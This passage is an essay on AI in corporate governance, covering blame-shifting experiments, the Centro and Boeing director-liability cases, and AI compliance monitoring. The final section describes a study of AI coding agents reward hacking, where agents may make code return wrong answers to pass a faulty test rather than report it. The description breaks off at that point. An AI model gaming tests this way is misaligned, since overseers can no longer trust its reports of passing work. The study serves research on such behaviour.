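Letting another person choose cut the divider's punishment by about 70%. The divider and delegate together still lost about five points, so nearly all the punishment had moved to the delegate. Dividers seem to have understood this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when receivers could not. In a repeated version, delegation became more common over ten rounds, and receivers never learned to punish it more.

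Using the die shifted much less of the blame away from the divider, whose punishment fell by a bit more than a third. The combined punishment of both players fell from about 5.0 points to 3.7. Some of the punishment disappeared, much as it does in a responsibility gap, even though everybody knew who had decided to use the die.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula that assigns responsibility by how much each player raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose observers initially put that probability at 30%. If delegating raises it to 40% and the delegate's choice then raises it to 100%, the divider caused 10 of the 70 percentage points of increase and bears one-seventh of the responsibility. The formula ignores increases due to chance, so with the same numbers, a divider who used the die would bear all of the responsibility. Actual receivers were more forgiving of dividers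 who used the die than the formula implies.

An AI system is like the human delegate in that it selects an outcome, and like the die in that nobody can take anything from it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested which similarity matters more in an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was a person in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the algorithm made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. Evaluators could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

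After a failure, evaluators gave an average of €0.85 to people who had used their own answers and €1.30 to people who had used the algorithm. When the delegate was a person instead of an algorithm, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

The evidence for this is thin. The "punishment" was only a smaller reward, and the result for the algorithm was barely significant at the usual statistical threshold. The researchers also did not directly test whether evaluators were more lenient about machines than about people. After a success, those who had used the algorithm received about €0.32 more than those who had not. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that evaluators may just have liked the use of an algorithm, regardless of the outcome.

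A board with an AI adviser still makes the decision itself, so experiments on advice fit its position better than experiments on delegation. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) showed 633 American evaluators the choices of people who could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had kept everything without advice. They spent less if an adviser had recommended keeping everything (4.33 for an AI adviser, 4.35 for a human) and more if the adviser had recommended sharing (6.03 for an AI, 6.21 for a human).

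By this measure, an AI adviser that endorses a bad deal gives directors some protection, but no more than a consultant would. One that warned against the deal would make matters worse for directors who went ahead. Evaluators also held people who had followed an AI slightly more responsible than those who had followed a human, by about two points on a 100-point scale. Managers may expect this. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advice to an algorithm's.

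Several other experiments suggest that machines are not good at absorbing blame. In studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants judging somebody else gave that person 9 to 14 points more responsibility if the teammate was an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that even when the human in a scenario had little agency, participants rated the human's blame at about 87 and the AI's at 57. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants thought an unfair offer was less appropriate if a machine made it on someone's behalf than if a person made it. Using a human go-between can also backfire. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that people punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision.

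An intermediary can also be blamed for an outcome she could not prevent. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, repeated the basic design of Bartling and Fischbacher but let the delegate choose only between two unfair outcomes. Delegating still spared dividers some punishment, and delegates were punished more than when the divider chose directly. An outside director who formally approves what a system has already decided could be in the delegate's position, which is another example of the moral crumple zone.

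If the law does not recognise an AI system as a legal person, any blame people would put on it must fall on someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. In many American states, a victim's share of the fault reduces her compensation. If 20% of the fault for a $100,000 loss moves from the AI to the victim,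 she may lose $20,000 that the company might otherwise have paid.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that people are willing to punish machines but get less of a sense of justice from it. So if a board shuts down a faulty system after a scandal, the public may still want somebody to resign.

All of this evidence concerns ordinary people's reactions, which matter for shareholder votes, press coverage and injury claims that go before a jury. It is less useful for predicting whether directors will have to pay for breaching their duties, because in Delaware a Chancery judge decides that without a jury, under standards that already protect directors from liability for most carelessness.

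### Checking the machine's answer

*Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes the most relevant experiment on judgement, in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Participants saw a recent price chart and privately predicted the price one month ahead, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). Some then discussed the share in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to their peers. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

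Consulting ChatGPT raised forecasts by $5.11 on average, and talking to peers lowered them by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved worse than their original ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely to do so.

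The finding on optimism is the most convincing of these. It does not depend on what Nvidia's shares did next, and it fits what language models do with price charts. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that the models' forecasts extended recent trends too far, were too optimistic and had ranges that were too narrow. The accuracy result depends partly on luck, because the optimists would have done better if Nvidia had risen faster. Decimals are also a doubtful measure of overconfidence, since some participants may just have copied the style of ChatGPT's answer.

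A larger problem with applying the experiment to boards is that participants who used ChatGPT could not talk to anyone, so the results do not separate the effect of AI from the effect of working alone. Directors normally consult software at home and then meet. If discussion kept the peer groups cautious, a board meeting may correct some of the optimism that directors pick up from AI, though it will correct less if they all consulted the same system beforehand.

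The Nvidia experiment also did not record whether participants checked ChatGPT's output. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making*, a secondary account whose figures should be treated with some caution, summarises an experiment that examined this more directly. Correct answers from an AI raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points above the baseline, and wrong answers lowered it by 15. Participants accepted wrong answers without scrutiny 73% of the time and overrode them 20% of the time. Their confidence rose with access to the AI, even though half of its answers were deliberately wrong.

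These numbers also show why people rely on AI. If half of its answers are wrong, users gain 25 points when it is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, which leaves them about five points better off overall. Accepting the AI's answers can therefore improve the average decision while letting most of the AI's errors through. That is a reasonable trade-off for routine forecasts but a poor one for a board, whose job includes catching the rare error that could ruin the company. Directors have more time than participants in an experiment and a legal duty to read critically, but they also have far more to read.

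People sometimes do worse by intervening in an AI system's decisions. The University of Michigan paper *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which of two ventures would raise more money. The best human forecasters among 346 managers and three investors were right in about three of five comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in nearly four of five. Combining human and AI forecasts gave worse results than using the AI alone. For forecasts like these, directors who defer to the system would make better decisions than those who adjust its answers. But they would have trouble explaining those decisions to shareholders, because their main reason would be the system's good record.

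Evidence on directors themselves is still scarce. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* compares human boards with a simulated all-AI board, but this tests AI as a replacement for directors rather than its effect on them. The executives at Giesswein benefited from AI when they questioned its output, but it is unclear whether people keep doing so as they get used to a system. Rønning (2026) has registered a trial on this with people in leadership roles, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*. One group receives AI advice on three business cases and the other only on the last, so the trial can test whether earlier experience with AI advice changes how much leaders rely on it.

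## Centro: directors who relied on the papers they were given

Courts have long had to decide what directors owe a company when they approve work that others prepared. One of the most thorough answers is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). Justice Middleton ruled that seven directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, broke the law when they approved its annual accounts without properly considering them. The case did not involve AI, but the directors' position was close to that of a board approving a paper that an AI adviser wrote.

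### Debts in the wrong column

Centro was two linked groups listed on the stock exchange, Centro Properties and Centro Retail. Company accounts separate debts due within twelve months from debts due later, because a company with large short-term debts may soon need money it cannot raise. On 6 September 2007 the board approved accounts in which the short-term debts of both groups were badly misstated.

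| | Short-term borrowings in the accounts | Actual short-term borrowings | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centro Properties | A$1,097 million | A$2,611 million | A$1,514 million |
| Centro Retail | Zero | A$598 million | A$598 million |

The accounts also left out guarantees that Centro Properties gave after the financial year ended in June, covering about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts. The board had already been warned, in a presentation on 2 August, that debt markets around the world had deteriorated significantly and that Centro had US$2.8 billion of temporary loans to refinance by the end of the year.

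The directors had the information they needed to spot the mistake. Brian Healey, the chairman, and Paul Cooper, who sat on the audit committee, both knew that Centro Properties had roughly A$2.5 billion of short-term debt. A note in the accounts explained in plain English that a loan counted as short-term unless the group had an unconditional right to put off repayment for at least a year. Anyone who remembered the A$2.5 billion had a reason to question the A$1.1 billion shown in the accounts, but nobody did.

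### The directors' defence

The directors argued that they had done what careful boards do. Centro had a qualified finance chief, and it had hired PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, to audit the accounts. Managers and auditors assured the board that the accounts met the required standards. Managers also wrote a paper on the accounting issues they thought deserved the board's attention, but it did not mention how they had classified the debt.

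Australia had recently adopted new accounting standards, and nobody had told the board that the test for short-term debt had changed. Centro Properties' preliminary results in August had wrongly shown all its borrowings as long-term. Staff later reclassified A$1.1 billion as short-term, which was still far too little, and did not tell the directors about the mistake or the change.

The directors also pointed to the volume of paper. ASIC, the regulator that brought the case, relied partly on two pages about Centro Retail's debt in a board pack of more than 1,180 pages. An auditor with over 40 years' experience testified that outside directors rarely catch a breach of accounting policy. A New Zealand ruling also supported their position. The court had cleared the directors of Feltex, a carpet maker, over a similar mistake with a bank loan, and the judge thought it "utterly unrealistic" to expect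 directors to apply specialist accounting standards themselves.

### Why the defence failed

Middleton accepted most of these facts, including that the finance chief and the auditors were competent and that the directors had no reason to distrust them. The directors lost because Australian law gives the board itself the task of approving the accounts. They could leave the drafting and technical checks to others, but each of them then had to read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what he already knew about the company. Middleton found that no director had "stood back, armed with his own knowledge", to do this.

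This reasoning is compatible with the Feltex ruling. Middleton agreed that directors need not master accounting standards. They only had to notice that the figure looked wrong and ask management about it, even if they were not sure it was wrong.

The judge was unsympathetic about the volume of paper, because a board can control what it receives and take more time to read it. But he allowed that complexity might excuse a director who missed something in a less significant document. This matters for AI advisers because most of what they draft is routine material that the board is not legally required to approve. A director is therefore much safer relying on an AI summary of an office refurbishment plan than on one of the accounts.

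It is fair to complain about hindsight here, because lawyers at a trial can lay the page showing A$2.5 billion beside the page showing A$1.1 billion, whereas the directors had seen them at different times among thousands of others. Middleton answered that the debts had appeared in the board's papers month after month. His answer is convincing for Healey and Cooper, who knew the sum, but less convincing for James Hall, who did not know in July how much debt was due within a year, although he had received the same papers.

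Centro also shows why several readers can be little better than one. All seven directors relied on the same managers and auditors, so they all missed the same thing, as a board might if every director read the same AI summary. A director today could instead ask an AI system to compare the draft accounts with a year of board papers, and it would probably find the mismatch within minutes.

### What the directors paid

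The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011) dealt with penalties two months later. Middleton accepted that the directors were honest but refused to excuse them. According to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*, the chief executive, Andrew Scott, had to pay A$30,000, and the finance chief, Romano Nenna, was banned from managing companies for two years. The six outside directors were neither fined nor banned, but the court declared that they had broken the law and ordered them to pay shares of the regulator's legal costs. The Australian Property Journal reported that ASIC had asked for bans of six to 18 months and fines of A$30,000 to A$60,000.

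According to a report on InvestSMART, the head of the Australian Shareholders' Association complained that the court had "let down the entire community". AICD's *Much ado about nothing*, a column for company directors, predicted that many of its readers would be somewhat relieved.

The directors were clearly accountable by Bovens's definition, because they had to explain themselves to a court that could punish them. But they bore little of the cost. By March 2011 the two Centro groups had spent A$22.3 million on the related lawsuits and ASIC's investigation, over 700 times the only fine. That money belonged to the shareholders, the same people the accounts should have informed.

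### Whom a director may rely on

Centro's directors had relied on people. Company statutes protect this kind of reliance, within limits, and they list whom it covers.

| Statute | Whom or what a director may rely on | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Corporations Act, section 189 | Employees she reasonably believes to be reliable and competent; professional advisers and experts; other directors and officers; board committees she does not sit on | Good faith and her own independent assessment |
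| Delaware, General Corporation Law, section 141(e) | The company's records; its officers, employees and board committees; other people with relevant expertise whom the company chose with reasonable care | Good faith |
| California, Corporations Code, section 309 | Officers and employees she believes to be reliable and competent; lawyers, accountants and other experts; board committees she does not sit on | Good faith, inquiry where circumstances call for it, and no knowledge that makes reliance unwarranted |

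Delaware's version is the most favorable to directors, because a director who meets its conditions is "fully protected". In Australia, the court only presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable, and the other side can try to prove that it wasn't.

An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a board committee. It may have more expertise than most consultants, but the statutes protect reliance on experts who are persons. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, reached this conclusion about section 189 in a May 2026 lecture, published as *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026).

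Delaware's "records" are the only category that covers things instead of people. Sales figures compiled by software probably fit it. The case for treating an AI valuation as a record because a company saved it in its files looks weak, since the requirement to choose experts with care would mean very little if saving an opinion made it a record.

Legally, directors can therefore rely on AI output only when a person supplies it, and the wording of the statutes makes this condition easy to meet. Section 189 covers information "given or prepared by" an employee, and the two American statutes cover information that an officer presents. A finance chief who hands the board an AI valuation has given or presented it, even if she did none of the analysis herself. The directors are then legally relying on her. Bell thinks they may also have to believe that she is competent at using AI responsibly.

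Delegation raises the same problem. Australian directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", which excludes AI. Bell leaves open what happens if the employee simply runs an AI system and passes on its decisions. A court might treat this as delegation to the AI in substance, in which case the directors would lose their protection.

### Buying a rival on an AI valuation

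Suppose the bakery chain is considering buying a rival that makes $10 million a year in profit. An AI system multiplies this by eight and values the business at $80 million. But $4 million of that profit comes from a supermarket contract that ends next year, and the system treated it as permanent. Without the contract, the same method gives $48 million. The board pays $80 million, so the company overpays by $32 million.

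Assume that the finance chief presented the valuation, that no director had a personal interest, and that the board questioned her about its assumptions over two meetings. None of the directors knew the contract was about to end.

A court would first consider whether the directors took enough care. In Delaware, directors breach this duty only through gross negligence, and the bakery's directors should easily avoid that finding because they met twice and asked real questions. In Australia, ordinary carelessness is enough, because the law requires the care a reasonable person would take in the director's position. The bakery's directors would probably pass this test too, though a judge might wonder why nobody had asked about the rival's largest customer.

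They could also use the reliance defence, since an officer had presented the figure, but the defence has limits even in Delaware. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court refused it to directors who had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who did not explain how he had arrived at the price. The bakery's directors would have a similar problem if their finance chief could say only that the software produced the $80 million figure. In Australia, directors must also assess the information independently, and Bell doubts that anyone can do this if the system's data and reasoning are unknown.

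Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that the directors acted properly, and a shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption. Australian courts currently make directors prove that they qualify for the rule's protection. They must have acted in good faith, without a material personal interest, after informing themselves as far as they reasonably thought appropriate, and with a rational belief that the purchase was good for the company. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who merely adopts an AI recommendation could meet these conditions, because the belief has to be her own and based on some reasoning. The bakery's directors would have a stronger case if they had their own reasons for the purchase, such as gaining the rival's shops in towns where the chain had none.

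If all this failed, Delaware directors would usually still have exculpation. Australia has no equivalent, and its Corporations Act forbids a company to exempt its directors from liability to the company. An Australian judge can excuse an honest director, but Middleton refused when Centro's directors asked him to.

The case would be much closer to Centro if the directors had read in an earlier board paper that the supermarket contract was ending and had failed to make the connection. A Delaware court would probably call this carelessness short of gross negligence, and an exculpation clause would cover the directors in either case. The finance chief would be more exposed, because a Delaware charter cannot shield officers from claims brought by the company or on its behalf. An Australian court could well find the directors in breach. No statute requires them to approve a valuation in the way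 they must approve accounts, but a large acquisition is among the decisions that most clearly belong to a board.

| What the directors did | Who would probably pay in Delaware | Who would probably pay in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the finance chief and knew nothing of the contract's end | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Had read about the contract's end but missed its significance | Shareholders, and possibly the finance chief | Shareholders at first, though directors could owe compensation and face penalties |
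| Adopted the system's figure without any officer presenting it or anyone questioning it | Shareholders, unless the court finds bad faith | Directors would be at serious risk |

The company might recover something from the AI supplier, depending on the contract between them. Directors may also have insurance against claims for carelessness.

In Delaware, whether the reliance defence covers AI makes little difference to what directors pay, because exculpation protects them anyway. The question matters more in Australia, where a regulator can bring the case and directors have fewer ways to avoid liability. Even there, Centro suggests that honest outside directors may face only a public ruling against them and a bill for legal costs.

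### Could an AI adviser be a shadow director?

Some people run a company without sitting on its board. Australian law calls a person a shadow director if the appointed directors habitually follow that person's instructions or wishes, and it imposes directors' duties on shadow directors. A company can be a shadow director because the law treats it as a person. Bell asked whether an AI system could be one too, and his short answer was no, because it has no legal personality.

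Bell was not entirely comfortable with that answer. The rule exists to cover whoever has real influence over a company, and an AI system could have a lot of it. Bell's example is Vital, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced as a board member in 2014. Vital was only an observer and had no vote, but the firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make any investment Vital did not support, which Bell considers close to a veto.

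Imposing duties on the software would achieve little, since it owns nothing that a court could take. Bell considers making the supplier or the company using the system liable instead, and asks whether it should matter if the company configured the system and chose its data. It probably should, because a controlling shareholder who secretly tunes the system to favour its own projects has instructed the board, whereas a supplier that sells the same product to thousands of boards has hardly instructed any of them. The existing rule might already cover that shareholder, because a person would be giving the instructions through the software.

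Directors may also face criticism for not using AI. Bell discusses several scholars who expect that the duty to be informed will grow into something like a duty to consult AI, at least for data-heavy decisions. He thinks the more ambitious versions go too far. A board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide, and it does not need to search all the information that exists.

### Two rulings from 2026

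*ASIC v Bekier*, decided in March 2026, was the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI. It concerned Star Entertainment, a casino company, and its handling of money-laundering risks. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived only minutes before it began. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that Justice Lee replied, as Middleton had, that boards control what they receive. He added that AI could help with the volume of papers if directors used it openly and under a formal policy, but that they would still have to analyse and understand the information themselves.

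Lee's remarks on AI did not decide the case. The court found two executives in breach and dismissed the claims against all seven outside directors, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* reports that the judge dismissed those claims because the outside directors would not have known about the executives' failings. Both executives later received bans and financial penalties, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). So Centro, whose directors had the crucial facts in their own papers, has not made outside directors liable for everything that managers fail to tell them.

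Bell describes the other ruling, by Lori Will in Delaware. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio did well. When the payment looked likely to fall due, Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid it. The company's lawyers warned that dismissing the studio's key employees would not cancel the payment and could bring a lawsuit. The chief executive asked ChatGPT for a strategy, followed most of its recommendations, and later deleted the chats. Will found that Krafton had breached the agreement by dismissing those employees without valid cause and taking over the studio's operations.

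This was a contract case, so Will did not have to decide whether the chief executive had breached his duties to Krafton. If she had needed to, a reliance defence would have looked hopeless, because his own lawyers had warned him. AI advice also leaves evidence: the chats were not confidential in the way legal advice is, and the other side used them at trial. Advice from a friend over lunch leaves no such record, so AI can make it easier for a court to find out how somebody reached a decision, provided the record survives.

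### Does a director have to understand the system?

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, develop a duty of "AI due care", which they present as a reading of the existing duty of care rather than a new duty. Under it, directors should be technologically literate, look ahead for risks, and build rule-of-law principles into their oversight of AI. They argue that courts defer to directors because the decisions are the directors' own judgement. If an opaque system in effect makes the choice, the business judgment rule protects directors who are no longer exercising that judgement.

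One objection is that nobody can understand these systems well enough. As Bell notes, even their designers apparently do not fully understand how they work, so a part-time director with a background in retail has little chance. If everyone breached the duty, liability would be a matter of bad luck, and capable people might refuse to join boards. Lawyers for the Centro directors similarly warned that a strict ruling would empty Australia's boardrooms overnight. Middleton did not believe them, because directors are well paid and hold prestigious positions.

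His ruling also suggests a better reply, that directors need to understand the output more than how it was produced. Centro's directors had to know what short-term debt was and notice that the figure contradicted what they knew, but they did not have to know how PwC conducted an audit. The bakery's directors could likewise ask what information the valuation used, which assumptions it depends on most, who checked it, and how accurate the system's earlier valuations have proved. Bell suggests a policy that would help, under which managers tell the board when they have used AI in a paper, how they used it and how they verified the result.

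This means directors can meet the duty, but comparing a figure with their own knowledge catches only the errors that knowledge can expose. If the AI valuation is wrong because of a subtle flaw in how the system estimates future demand, the directors may ask every sensible question and still approve it. Questioning the system directly is also less useful than questioning an auditor. Bell warns that AI gives confident answers and may readily change them when challenged, so its second answer is not necessarily better than its first.

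Montagnani and Passador fear that the documentation and traceability requirements in the EU's AI Act could encourage boards to produce records of oversight instead of exercising judgement. Centro gives this concern some support, because it had an audit committee, a signed letter from management and clearance from its auditors, and still nobody questioned the debt figure.

Since 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, has made the firms it regulates, such as stockbrokers, solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, whether they built the tools or bought them. A firm cannot blame its supplier or plead that the system was too complex to understand. This is simpler for an injured investor, who doesn't have to prove what any director knew. But because the rule holds the firm responsible, its shareholders may bear the cost, and no individual has to explain why the firm trusted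 the system.

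## Boeing: the duty to monitor, and what happens when AI does the monitoring

Centro's directors missed a figure that was already in their papers. A board can also fail by never setting up a way to learn of problems, a failure that Delaware law addresses through the duty of oversight. An AI system that monitors for legal and safety problems can help directors meet this duty. Having such a system may also protect them from liability, even when it misses something serious.

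### Three rulings on monitoring

The duty to monitor comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay about $250 million over payments to doctors who sent it patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The Court of Chancery thought the claim weak and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But it said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to the board. It also said that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the lack of good faith necessary for liability, a standard quoted in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide for boards by the law firm Akin Gump.

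In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a two-part test. Directors act in bad faith if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance department that reported to them regularly, and the staff's failures did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith. The court also classed bad-faith oversight failures as disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not cover them.

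*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first part of the test somewhat easier for shareholders to meet. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests for years, but the board had no committee or regular discussion on food safety. Blue Bell pointed to its safety manuals and government inspections, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the board itself had apparently made no effort to monitor the risk that mattered most to a food company. Petrin thinks this and later rulings have made Delaware's courts more open to claims about "mission critical" risks, though shareholders still rarely win.

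### What Boeing's board did not track

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, then sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf.

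In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Judge Morgan Zurn declined to dismiss the main claim. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true, and these were never tested at trial. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors, who heard about safety when managers chose to mention it.

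The complaint also met the second part of the test. Zurn considered the first crash a red flag, meaning a warning that directors may not ignore. The board responded with an optional telephone call, and in February 2019 it decided to postpone any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs. The second crash came a few weeks later. Zurn inferred bad faith partly because a director had told newspapers about prompt board action that, according to the complaint, never happened. Making up a safety discussion would suggest that the director knew the board should have held one.

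Because the claim belonged to Boeing, the pension funds also had to show that the board could not fairly decide for itself whether to sue. They did so by alleging specific facts indicating that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Many of these facts came from Boeing's internal records, which shareholders can demand to inspect before they sue. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) presents the case as evidence of how important such demands are. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The case therefore continued against the outside directors but not against the managers who had been closest to the aircraft.

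### Who paid the $237.5 million

The directors agreed in November 2021 to settle for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the pension funds, calls this the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. It was about 1.2% of the more than $20 billion the crashes had cost Boeing by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021).

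None of the settlement money came from the directors. Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021) says they would "cause their insurers" to pay the company, and AP's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* confirms that the directors owed nothing. Delaware does not let a company reimburse directors for a settlement they owe to that same company, since the company would be paying itself, but it does let the company buy them insurance. The insurance money therefore went to the company that held the policy, and the pension funds' lawyers asked for nearly $30 million of it. If they received that much, Boeing kept about $208 million.

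The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) suggests that companies may respond to settlements of this size by buying more insurance. That would protect directors' own money even further.

In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to have an independent chair, add a director with aerospace or safety experience, and hire an ombudsman for employees who report safety problems and fear retaliation. These measures addressed the gap alleged in the complaint more directly than the payment did. But they did not make Boeing's factories reliable, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight.

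### An alert that nobody reads

Boeing's board lacked a dependable flow of safety information, which an AI system could easily supply. The system could read every inspection report and employee complaint, look for patterns across factories and send the worst problems to the directors. A law firm's note on Mondaq lists risk monitoring among the common uses of AI by boards. If a board had such a system, a shareholder would struggle to argue that the directors had utterly failed to set up a way to monitor safety.

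Suppose the bakery chain installs such a system, which scores each alert from 0 to 100. Alerts above 80 go to the board, those from 50 to 80 go to the head of compliance, and the system files the rest without telling anyone. In March a laboratory finds traces of peanut on a production line for bread labelled nut-free. Factory managers have dismissed dozens of similar results as laboratory errors, and the system has learned from their decisions, so it scores this one 31. In April a customer with a peanut allergy eats the bread and dies.

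The directors set up a system for the company's most important risk and read its reports every quarter. They never saw this alert, so they cannot have consciously ignored it. The head of compliance didn't see it either. She had set the lower limit at 50 because her team could investigate only about thirty alerts a week, which may have been careless but was hardly disloyal. The AI system has no intentions that a court could judge. The factory managers come closest to bad faith if they dismissed the earlier results to keep the line running. If they honestly believed the laboratory was wrong, they were at most careless, and they may not have known that the system was learning from their dismissals.

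Quite possibly nobody acted in bad faith, even though somebody died and the company had the warning in its files. The directors would have a strong defence under *Stone*, since AmSouth's directors also had a reporting system that failed because of what happened below board level. That conclusion would change if the directors had known more.

| What the directors knew or did | Would a Delaware court probably find bad faith? |
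|---|---|
| They reviewed the system's reports and had no sign of a problem | No |
| The alert was in one board pack, and every director overlooked it | Probably not, because a single oversight looks like carelessness |
| An audit had told them that the system scored many serious hazards too low, and they did nothing | Quite possibly, because the audit was a red flag about the system itself |
| They raised the limit to 80 so that fewer awkward alerts would reach them | Yes, if shareholders could prove the motive |

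Under this test, a board that receives forty alerts a quarter and cannot tell why the system chose them still has a reporting system, and it has not consciously ignored any particular danger. Directors could therefore lower their risk of liability by buying software they do not understand. Petrin notes that nobody has yet tested Delaware's oversight rules on AI. He expects managers to have more trouble spotting dangers because these systems are opaque, and a breach of duty is harder to prove when managers could not have foreseen the danger.

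*Marchand* limits this somewhat. Blue Bell's manuals did not help its directors because courts look at the board's own effort, and a court might likewise give a board little credit for software it bought and then forgot. Akin Gump points out that AI oversight has no settled minimum standard, whereas law and stock-exchange rules prescribe the basic form of audit committees. Directors therefore cannot be sure that a given arrangement is enough.

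A sensible standard would require the board to know how often its monitoring system fails. The bakery could enter fifty invented hazards into the system each quarter and tell the directors how many reached a person. If only 35 did, the directors would know that the system was missing 30% of them, even if no one could explain its scoring. They would then have to fix the problem or justify accepting it. Without such tests, directors can truthfully say that they saw no warning, and a system that misses more hazards will show them fewer warnings.

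### What the logs can prove

AI monitoring can also make it harder for directors to defend themselves, because software can record every alert, its score, who opened it and when. In the Boeing case, shareholders had to reconstruct from minutes and emails what the board had and hadn't discussed. A log showing that six directors opened the same safety alert in November and did nothing until March would be much stronger evidence of a conscious failure. Krafton's chief executive had a similar problem when his conversations with ChatGPT appeared at trial.

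But shareholders have to obtain the logs first. Since 2025 Delaware's company statute has mostly limited inspections before a lawsuit to formal documents, such as minutes and materials that the board received. Shareholders could normally inspect an alert that the system sent to the directors, but probably not the peanut alert, because it never left the system. They could demand it once their claim had survived dismissal, but they might need it to get that far. Regulators and prosecutors have their own powers to demand documents, so they may have a better chance of finding it.

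Directors therefore face legal risk from logs mainly over warnings that reached them. This gives a cautious board a bad reason to set a high limit for triggering alerts, so that it receives few and leaves little evidence of having ignored any. A court could treat deliberately avoiding warnings as bad faith, but a board can also have a legitimate reason for a high limit, because directors who receive thousands of alerts will miss the important ones. The board could remove some of the doubt about its motive by recording why it chose the limit and who advised it.

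### AI agents that watch other AI agents

The bakery's monitor tracked people, but as companies give more work to AI agents, compliance systems will increasingly monitor other AI systems. Those agents may learn from what the monitor lets through.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely produced the answers the tests expected, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer needed to pass.

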